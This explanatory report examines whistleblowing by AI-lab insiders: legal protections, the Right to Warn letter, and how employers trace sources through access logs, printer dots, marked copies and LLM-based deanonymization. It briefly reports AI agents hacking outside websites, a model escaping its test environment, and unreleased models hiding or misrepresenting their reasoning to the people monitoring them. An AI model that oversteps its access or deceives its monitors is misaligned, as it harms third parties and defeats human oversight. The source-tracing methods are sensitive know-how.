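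The evaluator is an *insider*, an employee or contractor with authorised access to the information she reports. Her *recipient* could be a journalist, a regulator, a lawyer, a support organisation or a channel inside the company.

| | Arab Spring activist | AI-lab evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A state, with police, courts and often control of the phone and internet companies | An employer, with managers, security staff and lawyers |
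| What the adversary observes | National networks, and any device it has infected or seized | Work laptops and accounts, the office network, and who opened which file |
| Possible sources | Often thousands, such as everyone at a march | At most 3,000 staff, and probably the eight who opened the file |
| What the source discloses | Opinions, or events that many people saw | A confidential fact that few people know |
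| Who must believe it | The public and foreign media | Someone who can make the lab respond, such as a regulator, journalist or board member |
| Harm if exposed | Prison, torture or death, and danger to friends and relatives | Dismissal, lost shares, a lawsuit, trouble finding another job |
| Remedy in court | Little or none; in Bahrain a court imposed the punishment | Possible, if a law covers both the report and its recipient |

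The lab has much less power over the network than a state does. Bahrain's government could require an internet provider to name the customer behind an IP address, while a private company would normally have to persuade a court to order the disclosure. The lab also can't see what the evaluator does on her own phone at home, unless she has installed company software on it.

The lab does have a short list of suspects, so even a weak clue can identify the source. Suppose a newspaper article reveals that the source was travelling on a certain day, which is true of one employee in 20. Among 3,000 staff, that leaves about 150 people. But if the lab knows that the source is one of the eight who opened the file, the chance that none of the evaluator's seven colleagues was travelling that day is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, which would leave her as the only suspect.

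Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 cases of whistleblowing in government and business from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing damaged the career prospects of between 43% and 57%. Four received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies. Beri and Baker drew the cases from lists of notable whistleblowers, so the figures may not hold for ordinary ones. They think this bias probably explains why only 13% reported anonymously, since anonymous sources are less likely to become famous.

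AI employees can also have a lot of money at stake. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff work "at will", meaning the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and that they could then lose lucrative future payouts.

### What insiders can see

Most of what outsiders know about AI models comes from what the developers choose to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. They averaged 47% for disclosing their models' risks, 31% for disclosing what they do to reduce those risks, and 15% for disclosing the models' effects once in use.

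For example, a company may publish a summary of its evaluation results, while its evaluators can see the individual runs, the tests the summary leaves out, and how the company dealt with outside testers. Bommasani and colleagues want companies to disclose how much time and access outside testers get, who pays them, and whether they are free to publish their findings. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics thought METR got too little time and access.

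Insiders also work with models that nobody outside can use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. Outsiders can't check these claims. An Anthropic mathematician did use an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which can be checked without access to the model, but the proof only shows how capable the model is.

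A company can know about a security failure long before the public does. Nolan describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew about it for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers revealed it. The company has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

Insiders can compare what a company has promised with what it does. If a lab's published safety policy requires tests before each release, only staff are likely to know whether anyone skipped one to meet a deadline.

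### When nobody has broken the law

A lab that ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following the steps in its policy. The evaluator's case is less clear. If a law requires the safety report to be accurate, or if investors relied on it, the contradiction might be illegal. If the test used an early version of the model, there may be nothing wrong.

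Who is likely to act on an employee's report depends on what kind of conduct it describes. A regulator generally needs a breach of a rule that it enforces. A journalist can publish a story about lawful conduct but has to be confident that it is true. The company's board can enforce the company's own policy, but reporting to it may be awkward. At OpenAI, according to Transformer, the whistleblower channels run through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. Activists in Syria who filmed soldiers firing on a crowd did not need to point to a Syrian law against it, because foreign viewers could see for themselves what was wrong.

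The employee's safety also depends on the law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person, since most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. By their account, California's AI safety law, SB 53, covers warnings about danger only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The evaluator would find it hard to say whether 4 escapes in 50 runs meet that threshold.

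Many insiders doubt their own judgement on such questions. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes a survey of employees at leading AI developers in which roughly half weren't confident they could tell whether something they had observed was a serious cause for concern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a support organisation, offers them a service called Third Opinion. An employee anonymously submits a question that contains no confidential information, and AIWI passes it to independent experts and returns their answers through an encrypted tool. The evaluator could ask, for example, whether escapes by an early version of a model usually matter for the final one. The answer would help her decide whether to pursue her concern, but the experts can't tell her which version the lab tested.

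### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to inform governments and none to inform the public. They said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves, and that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks were not yet regulated.

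The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would not use agreements to forbid criticism about risks, or take away critics' vested financial benefits.
- They would provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
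- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The letter doesn't define "verifiably anonymous". Presumably it means employees should be able to check that the process hides their names, rather than having to trust the company.

Six of the letter's 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The anonymous signatories lost little credibility, because seven others had given their names and the letter contained no specific allegation to check. Anonymity would hurt the evaluator's credibility more, because her whole report is a specific allegation about one test.

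Before the letter appeared, press coverage had already made OpenAI back down over an exit agreement that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign at the risk of nearly $2 million in shares. Companies and lawmakers have since done some of what the letter asked for. In its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft promises that employees who report concerns can stay anonymous and will be protected from retaliation. California passed SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass such protections. But policies only help people who know about them, and most of the insiders in the survey that The Cognitive Revolution describes didn't know whether their company had one.

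Employees now also speak up publicly in much larger numbers. In early 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter supporting Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Engadget reports that all the signatories were verified current employees. In July, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, and the statement revealed nothing confidential, so an Anthropic employee took little risk by signing it.

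Specific information about what happens inside the labs still tends to come out anonymously. AIWI has documented 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of insiders at AI and big technology companies who raised concerns, and finds that anonymous reports through journalists now far outnumber public ones. Insiders may have more and more reason to stay anonymous. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 fear that the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from speaking up. OpenAI has publicly denied firing them for raising concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

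### The case for lab secrecy

Labs have good reasons unrelated to whistleblowing to restrict and record access to their systems. The most obvious is to protect a model's *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the weights back. Outside experts therefore want labs to monitor their own staff. Bommasani and colleagues call weights high-value assets that labs must protect from theft by insiders as well as outsiders. They mention access controls and insider-threat detection among the measures identified in earlier work, and complain that it is unclear whether leading developers use them.

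Training methods are valuable too, and harder to protect, since an employee can explain one to a competitor in conversation. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities from outside by *distillation*, training another model on its answers. Willison (2026) quotes Amodei's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Watching employees wouldn't stop distillation, but the call shows how seriously Anthropic takes copying. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. A company seems unlikely to accept such a delay just to catch whistleblowers.

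Confidentiality rules also stop well-meaning employees from deciding on their own which outsiders to trust. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who says that California law protects reports made inside the company, to the government or to law enforcement, but not to the press or private organisations. He knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety groups and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. An outside group may have poor security, and an employee may not realise that a document about a safety test also describes how to defeat a safeguard. The Right to Warn letter partly accepts this argument. It says that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one exists.

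The same rules also hide evidence of danger. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this as the most important reason to pay attention to whistleblowing in AI, because intellectual property protections often keep crucial information from the public. Bommasani and colleagues think the conflict between secrecy and disclosure is smaller than it looks, because companies can publish general details about risks without weakening security, share specific vulnerabilities first with those able to fix them, and give sensitive commercial information to a government that can keep it safe.

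*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a paper on how inspectors could check whether AI developers comply with a treaty, describes a similar compromise. The developer and the inspectors would agree in advance on what whistleblowers may disclose. Whistleblowers could be allowed to give a general description of a possible violation and enough information to investigate it, but not to transfer models, data or code digitally, except through technology that keeps them confidential.

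The evaluator could easily stay within such limits by describing the contradiction in a few sentences, without including code or explaining how the model got out. This should satisfy most of the lab's legitimate security concerns, but it doesn't hide her, because a log that can catch a thief also records that she opened the file. The lab can't reasonably be expected to switch that log off.

### What carries over from dissidents

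Tor can still hide the link between the evaluator and her recipient if she uses it on her own laptop at home, where the lab doesn't see the connection. On the office Wi-Fi, the lab could see that someone had connected to Tor, and she might be the only person who had done so that day, like the suspect in the Harvard bomb threat.

The evaluator should also avoid devices that the lab controls. Syrian attackers had to trick people into installing DarkComet before reading their messages, but her employer already administers her work laptop and may be able to record what she types and copies on it. An encrypted messenger there therefore gives her little protection.

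She also should not rely on a single intermediary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a developer might block or alter whistleblowers' messages as well as retaliate against them. A company hotline gives the developer a chance to interfere with her messages. A second route, such as an outside lawyer, makes that harder, but each additional person who knows her name could reveal it.

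### Which assumptions fail

Activists were safest in a large crowd, which the evaluator doesn't have. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, whose author describes being threatened by the leader of an AI lab, warns that journalists can keep a source's name private but can't prevent others from working it out by "process of elimination". A lab is also small compared with most organisations in the famous cases. Beri and Baker estimate that the median employer in their sample had about 38,000 staff.

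*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a way to hide a whistleblower among their colleagues. Every employee would visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that the developer couldn't tell who had reported something. This may be impractical at a company like the chipmaker TSMC, with around 100,000 employees, but a lab of 3,000 might manage it if someone could oblige it to take part. The visits wouldn't hide who knew the reported information, though. If the inspectors then asked the lab about the 50-run test, it could still look up the eight people who had opened the file.

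Tor also works best against an adversary who watches from a distance. The evaluator's managers assign her work, sit in meetings with her, and may remember that she objected to the last release. This makes even checking whether she is right risky. To learn which version of the model the test used, she would have to ask a colleague or open more files, and either could draw attention to her. A Syrian near the border could escape surveillance by switching to a Lebanese network, but the evaluator can only look into the test at the lab.

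The third assumption is that others can check the evidence without its author's help. Editors could compare protest footage with satellite images and other people's videos. Independent researchers could uncover the German wiki incident because the agents had acted on someone else's website. But the evaluator's test left no trace outside the lab. If she sends a journalist the results, he can't rerun the test, and a forger could easily have typed the same table. He can ask the lab. If it replies that the results are genuine but come from an early version of the model, he will need someone who knows how the evaluators ran the test to tell him whether that is true. The evaluator is the person most likely to know, but he can't ask her if she has made herself impossible to contact.

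## How can an employer find the source when the connection is hidden?

An employer can often find a source without seeing any of the source's internet traffic. It lists the people who knew the leaked information, then looks for records that shorten the list, which are usually plentiful. Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026) notes that many organisations expect never to identify a leaker, even though the workplace is now "more heavily documented".

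### Counting the suspects

Researchers often measure anonymity in *bits*. If N people are equally likely to be the source, the employer's uncertainty is log₂ N bits. That is roughly how many yes-or-no questions the employer would need to identify the source if each answer ruled out half the remaining people.

In the example of the AI-lab evaluator, eight people had opened the file with the 50-run test. Suppose 60 people had opened it instead. A newspaper story repeats something a manager said at a meeting about the results, and twelve of the 60 attended that meeting. Three of those twelve, including the evaluator, had told managers that the published safety report was wrong.

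| What the lab believes about the source | Record it would use | People left | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at the lab | Staff list | 3,000 | 11.6 |
| Opened the file | Access log | 60 | 5.9 |
| Attended the meeting | Calendar invitation | 12 | 3.6 |
| Had objected internally | Emails to managers | 3 | 1.6 |

Sending the report over Tor would not change any number in the table, because none of these records concerns the evaluator's connection to the journalist. Tor only hides one further clue, by keeping her visit to the newspaper's page for tips out of the office network's logs. With three suspects left, a record of that visit would probably be enough for the lab to identify her.

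The table overstates how certain the lab should be. Someone who opened the file might have described it to a friend, so the source may not be among the 60. The last row is even less reliable, since people who never complained to a manager also talk to journalists. Suppose the lab thinks an objector is ten times as likely as anyone else at the meeting to have talked to the journalist. Each of the three objectors then has a 10/39 probability of being the source, or about 26%, and each of the other nine has a 1/39 probability, or about 3%. For unequal probabilities the uncertainty is −Σ p log₂ p, which comes to 2.7 bits rather than 1.6.

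Under the same assumption, objecting made the evaluator nearly eight times as likely a suspect before she had told anyone outside the lab. If she had kept quiet, there would have been two objectors and ten others at the meeting, and the probability that she was the source would have been 1/30, or about 3%. If she had then gone to the newspaper, most of the suspicion would have fallen on the two objectors, who had not leaked anything.

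An employee who raises a concern internally under her own name and gets no satisfactory answer becomes a suspect in any later disclosure of the same facts. There are still good reasons to ask inside first. A manager might know that the test behind her concern used an early version of the model, which would leave nothing to report.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an employer has treated its critics as suspects. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 had all posted publicly in September about safety or slowing frontier AI development, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out, but hasn't specified which information. The researchers deny mishandling information and deny any part in a leak to the news site The Information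 about models that are harder to monitor.

By their account, OpenAI's stated reasons concern ordinary traces of office work. Jasmine Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Tomek Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Associated Press reports that he considered talking to METR part of his job. No outside review has tested either side's account.

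### Files, printers and marked copies

The best-known American case of tracing a source through access records involved a print log. In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency in Georgia, printed a classified report on Russian attempts to hack US election systems. She mailed it to the news site The Intercept, so sending it created no internet traffic for anyone to watch.

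The FBI affidavit filed with the criminal complaint describes how the NSA found Winner. The news outlet gave the agency a copy of the report while asking about it. The pages appeared creased, which suggested someone had printed them and carried them out of the building. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and a search of their desk computers found that only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet. Agents arrested her on 3 June, two days before the article appeared, and a court later sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

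Winner's emails were about a podcast, and she had sent them weeks before she printed the report. They mattered only because just six people had printed it. If one person in 100 has written to a particular news site at some time, the chance that at least one of the other five had done so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

The pages The Intercept published also carried a faint grid of yellow dots, which many colour printers add to every sheet to encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing. Outside researchers decoded the dots within days. The affidavit doesn't mention them, and the agency didn't need them because it already knew who had printed the report.

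An employer can also mark copies deliberately. It gives each recipient of a memo a slightly different version, with a changed word or an extra space, and compares any leaked copy with its list. A memo with 12 places where the text can take one of two forms has 2¹² = 4,096 possible versions, enough to give each of 3,000 staff their own. Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in 2022 that Tesla had once identified a leaker by varying the number of spaces between sentences. The method works only if the employer sees the leaked copy or a close quotation from it.

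Dates narrow the list further. If a reporter calls the lab about the 50-run test, security staff can check who opened the file in the previous two weeks. If 15 of the 60 did, the uncertainty falls from 5.9 bits to 3.9. An outside auditor who asks for that file soon after receiving a report gives the lab a similar clue.

### A chatbot that searches for leaks

To use an access log, an investigator must first identify the document a story came from, which can be slow in a company with millions of files and messages. OpenAI has reportedly automated this step. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a February 2026 report by The Information, which cites a person familiar with the matter. When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and employees' emails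 and Slack messages. The tool looks for files or channels containing the published information, lists who had access to them, and suggests possible sources.

The account doesn't explain what is special about this version. The Decoder notes that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that could serve the purpose. Employees can ask it for complex data analyses in ordinary language, and it draws on information in Slack messages, Google Docs and elsewhere.

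It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone with the tool. The public account comes from one unnamed person and is weak evidence of how well the tool works, but the method is plausible. It follows the first steps of the table above, from a published fact to a file and from the file to a group of people. The resulting list of people may be longer than one from an access log, because it includes everyone who could have opened the file, not just those who did. But a tool that can search Slack could also find an old message in which somebody complained about the same test.

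Such a tool lets a company investigate every story with little effort. A security team working by hand might investigate only the most damaging leaks, so an employee who revealed something minor could expect the company to let it go.

### Work computers and office networks

Software on a work computer may record which files someone opened, printed or copied to a USB stick, whether or not the computer uses Tor, and a company can check these records long afterwards. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) describes the complaint, in which Apple accuses an engineer of keeping his Apple laptop after he moved to OpenAI in January and using a login flaw to get into Apple's network storage. Apple alleges that he downloaded dozens of files, and quotes a message in which he told a former colleague that his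 access still worked and called it "so funny". No court has tested these claims. The case involves a competitor rather than a disclosure in the public interest, but an employer investigating a whistleblower could look for the same evidence of downloads and careless messages.

On an office network, using Tor can itself be a clue, as it was in a bomb threat case at Harvard. On the morning of 16 December 2013, someone emailed people at the university threats that named four buildings. According to an FBI agent's affidavit, the sender used a disposable email service and reached it through Tor. Tor hid his network address, but investigators could tell he had used Tor, so they could look for Tor users. Harvard checked its wireless network logs and found that a student, Eldo Kim, had connected to Tor in the hours before the emails arrived. An agent interviewed him that evening and he confessed,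 saying he had wanted to avoid an exam.

The affidavit doesn't give the number of other people on campus who had used Tor that morning. According to Perry, the logs pointed to a single user, which would leave no uncertainty if the sender was on campus. If 40 people had been using Tor, the logs would have left 5.3 bits of uncertainty, and the agent would have had 40 people to interview. The sender could have been anywhere in the world, so even if the logs contained only Kim's name, it took his confession to establish that he sent the threats.

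An employer that runs both the office network and the hotline that receives reports can compare when someone connected to Tor with when a message arrived. This is a crude form of traffic confirmation, an attack that Tor's designers did not aim to prevent. A match is much weaker evidence when many employees use Tor throughout the day, or when the system sends dummy messages as cover.

### What OpenAI found when it investigated

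A criminal case from October 2026 shows in unusual detail what records an AI lab can draw on. The case concerns alleged covert recording, and nothing in the published accounts suggests whistleblowing. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder around 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding it there about two days earlier. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

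The contents of the recorder were encrypted. The evidence that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) lists from the complaint came from elsewhere:

- Security cameras showed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use it.
- He had allegedly asked a workplace software tool about buildings, meeting rooms, calendars, and where executives and outside partners met. The BBC dates these questions to between 17 August and 16 September.
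- A chatbot account associated with his wife, which shared several identifiers with his own, had allegedly received questions about building, hiding and remotely accessing a recorder. Some mentioned the unique network address of the device that OpenAI later found.
- On 5 October he allegedly returned to the room and seemed to look behind the television. The same day he left a bag in another room, where security staff found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder.

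OpenAI also used its own AI models to identify the device and where it came from. The engineer's lawyer says the allegations seem "wholly out of character", and the case has not gone to trial. Prosecutors have since alleged that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

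If the allegations are true, encrypting the recordings did nothing to hide who had made them. The questions to the workplace tool also dated from weeks before anyone knew there was a crime to investigate. A search for a meeting room looks harmless at the time, but the company can still check the record when it later has a reason to look.

A whistleblower would normally face a less powerful investigation than this engineer did. The engineer allegedly left a physical object in a building full of cameras, and the FBI took part in the investigation. An employer acting alone can't force another company to hand over a chatbot account that belongs to an employee's wife. An AI lab may not need another company's help if the chatbot is its own. The Justice Department hasn't named the chatbot in this case, but if it was ChatGPT, OpenAI already had the questions.

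The case may also make future sources easier to find. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls are sensible protection against spies, but they also mean that fewer people will have seen any given document when somebody reports its contents.

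### Identifying an author from text

Some employees discuss their work online under a pseudonym, and sometimes an employer reads a report in the source's own words. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, have made it much easier to work out who wrote such texts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

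The researchers chose 338 users whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they would know each user's real identity. An LLM summarised each user's comments, and the researchers removed names, usernames and links. They then gave the summary to an LLM agent, which searched the web for a person who fitted it. The agent named the right person in 226 cases, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 and almost always gave no answer in the rest. Its *precision*, the share of its answers that were correct, was 226/251, or 90%.

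Each profile cost between $1 and $4, so a company could investigate 3,000 pseudonymous accounts for $3,000 to $12,000. Lermen and colleagues think the models mostly find the same clues a skilled human investigator would, such as a job, a city or an unusual project. But few organisations could afford to put a human investigator on every account.

The researchers also tested the agent on people who had expected some privacy. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, and the researchers ran the agent on 33 who had described their past research. They judged that it correctly identified nine and misidentified two, although they had no certain way to check.

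A web search engine is hard to study, so Lermen and colleagues also built a system that searches a fixed set of candidates. For matching LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, it works in four steps:

1. *Extract.* An LLM turns each person's posts into a short description of who they seem to be.
2. *Search.* The system converts each description into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and retrieves the 100 closest candidates.
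3. *Reason.* An LLM picks the best match among the 100, or none. A more capable model then compares the pair in detail.
4. *Calibrate.* The model gives its confidence in the match, and the system answers only above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means fewer answers but a larger share of correct ones.

Researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were correct, their system found 45.1% of the matches. Without its reasoning step it found 4.4%, and an older statistical method found 0.1%. An employer with a staff list faces a similar task if it wants to know which anonymous critics work for it.

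The people in the sample were probably easier to identify than real sources would be. They had linked to their LinkedIn pages from a discussion site, so they weren't trying to hide, and even with their names removed, they may have written more freely about their jobs than someone who was. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that their results may overstate how many people such a system would find. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real cases, because a well-calibrated system should not be wrong more often about cautious people. That seems reasonable but remains untested, since nobody can check guesses about people who have stayed anonymous.

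### Recognising a writing style

The Hacker News system mostly used what people wrote about. *Stylometry* identifies authors by how they write, using features such as sentence length, punctuation and common words. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its software calculates about a dozen features of a text, including average word length and a readability score, and gives the figures to an LLM, which estimates how likely two texts are to have the same author.

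They tested it on news articles. The agent was given a set of known target authors and had to work out which articles in a mixed pile each had written. Half the pile came from other people. The F1 scores below combine precision and recall (the share of true matches found), and a perfect score is 1.

| Target authors | 10 writing samples each | 200 samples each | 500 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
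| 1 | 0.674 | 0.801 | 0.827 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.551 | 0.595 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.363 |

A simple method that only measured how similar the texts were in overall meaning scored 0.500 with one target and 0.167 with three. The agent was clearly better, but it needed many samples, and the benefit levelled off at around 300 per author. Without a list of targets, the agent had to find its own candidates, and its first choice was right for only 7.8% of articles, even with a large database of journalists' earlier work.

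An employer has both a list of targets and plenty of writing samples, because it stores years of its staff's emails and chat messages. But Zhang and Zhang compared news articles with other news articles, and people write differently in a chat message than in a formal complaint. Editing also weakens the evidence. When an LLM rewrote the articles to remove the features that had revealed the author, the score with one target fell from 0.827 to 0.561, close to that of the simple method.

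### A short report and a closed list

The evaluator's report might be 300 words long, which would make it much harder to match than a long posting history, though neither study tested anything quite like it. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users, split each user's film discussions into two sets of posts, and tried to match the sets. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

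Having fewer candidates helps the investigator, but perhaps less than expected. In the Hacker News experiment, recall at 90% precision was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000. The amount of identifying detail in the text seems to matter more than the number of candidates, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different data.

A short list helps the employer even more by letting it combine weak evidence from the text with what it already knows. Suppose the report's style fits the evaluator four times as well as anyone else. If all 3,000 staff are otherwise equally likely to have written it, the probability that she did is 4/(4 + 2,999), or about 0.1%. If only the three objectors could have written it, the probability is 4/(4 + 2), or 67%.

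That calculation assumes the author is on the list. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens when she may not be. Let π be the probability that the author is on the list. If she is, the method names her with probability T and someone else with probability F. If she isn't, it still names somebody with probability G. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G).

For example, suppose T = 0.5, F = 0.1 and G = 0.2. If the author is certainly on the list, 83% of the names the method gives are correct. If there is only an even chance that she is on it, the figure falls to 63%. A lab that trusted its access log too much would therefore trust the style comparison too much, and might blame one of the three objectors for a leak by a fourth person who had heard the information over lunch.

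A prosecutor could not convict anyone on a 63% or 67% probability. An employer may need less certainty, since most American employees work at will. It can also leave a suspect out of meetings or take her off a project without telling her why. This also endangers the source's innocent colleagues, because an employer that suspects the wrong person may never find out.

An employer can use writing style to identify a source only if it sees what the source wrote. A journalist usually puts the information in his own words, but a company hotline delivers the original text. Either way, the employer sees the facts, which are usually the better clue. "Four escapes in 50 runs" probably matches one file at the lab, which narrows the search to the 60 people who opened it. A vaguer claim that the model had sometimes escaped in testing might match dozens of files opened by several hundred people, but it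 would also give a journalist much less to check.

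## Who has to know the reporter's name for a claim to be checked?

Often only one trusted person has to know the reporter's name, and a recipient can sometimes check a claim without knowing it. Recipients more often need the reporter to keep answering questions than to give a name.

Suppose the AI-lab evaluator sends a journalist the results of the 50-run test, in which the model broke out of its test environment four times. He has four things to establish:

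| What he has to establish | What would settle it | Does he need her name? | Does he need a continuing conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She works at the lab | A staff badge, a payslip, a colleague who vouches for her | Usually, because ordinary proof of a job has a name on it | No, one exchange may be enough |
| The document is authentic | A second copy from someone else, or the lab's confirmation | No | It helps |
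| The claim is true | The lab's records, other witnesses, a repeat of the test | No | It helps, because she knows where to look |
| He has read the document correctly | An explanation from someone who knows how the lab runs its tests | No | Yes, with her or another insider |

Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues interviewed five reporters and editors at the Guardian for *CoverDrop White Paper* (2025) and found that a source who makes contact anonymously rarely stays completely anonymous to the journalist as an investigation goes on. Their example is a journalist who has to confirm that a source works for the company she is accusing. Strictly, he needs to know only that she is on the staff, and cryptographers have proposed ways to prove this without revealing a name.

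A reporter's job matters most when she offers only her word, because it is then the main reason to believe her. Who she is matters much less if she supplies a document that the recipient can authenticate in some other way. Researchers accepted the Blue Coat logs from Syria without knowing who had leaked them, because other evidence supported the logs.

Documents have become harder to authenticate. In *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), the editor Sandrine Rigaud warns that AI makes it easier to forge convincing "hacked" material. Showing a document to the lab to ask whether it is genuine can expose the source. The Intercept showed the NSA a copy of the printout Reality Winner had leaked, and the copy helped the agency find her. If the evaluator can suggest another way to check the document, the journalist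 can put off asking the lab.

A genuine document can still mislead him, for example if the results come from an early version of the model. The word "breakout" also needs explaining, since it could mean that the model reached the open internet or only that it read a file outside its folder. Rigaud says that checking is easier with a source like Mark MacGann, who gave the Guardian more than 100,000 records from Uber and was ready to help journalists understand them. She calls such sources the exception. MacGann is now publicly known, but he could have explained the records just as well under a pseudonym. Answering questions is risky, though, because each published answer can shorten the employer's list of suspects.

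Knowing the source's name also lets the journalist look into their history and motives. Beri and Baker found that at least a third of the whistleblowers in their 30 cases seemed to have a grudge, although at least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral reasons. A grudge is a reason to look harder for evidence that doesn't depend on the source, but it doesn't make the claim false.

### What different recipients ask for

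The staff who run a company's own reporting channel need the reporter's name least. If an evaluator anonymously tells the lab's compliance staff that a particular test contradicts the safety report, they can open the file, ask the engineers which version they tested, and run the test again. They also don't need to prove that their own document is real. But the evaluator has more reason to hide her name from them than from anyone else.

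A regulator with the power to demand records can do much of the same checking, provided it knows what to ask for. The EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, accepts anonymous reports from insiders through its whistleblower tool. It also runs a separate channel for complaints under the same law. On its *AI Act Complaints Tool* page, the European Commission tells complainants to give their identity and contact details so that officials can assess the complaint properly. The whistleblower tool instead provides an inbox for follow-up questions. This suggests that officials mainly need a way to reach the person, which doesn't require a name.

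A regulator can also keep a name within one team. According to the European Central Bank's privacy statement, its whistleblowing unit receives reports about banks and decides whether they are relevant, but doesn't investigate them. The unit forwards relevant reports with a note that leaves out the informant's personal data, unless the informant has explicitly agreed to include it or another exception applies. The investigators can then work on the case without knowing who reported it.

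Journalists can't demand records, so they depend more on the source. In 2019, Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues held a workshop with 20 journalists and security experts from British news organisations, which they describe in *CoverDrop* (2022). One participant said that sources want to build trust before they hand over material, and estimated that less than 10% of what readers send in becomes a story. The Guardian journalists whom Hugenroth and colleagues interviewed preferred to build that trust in person, although a source who meets a reporter is much less anonymous to him.

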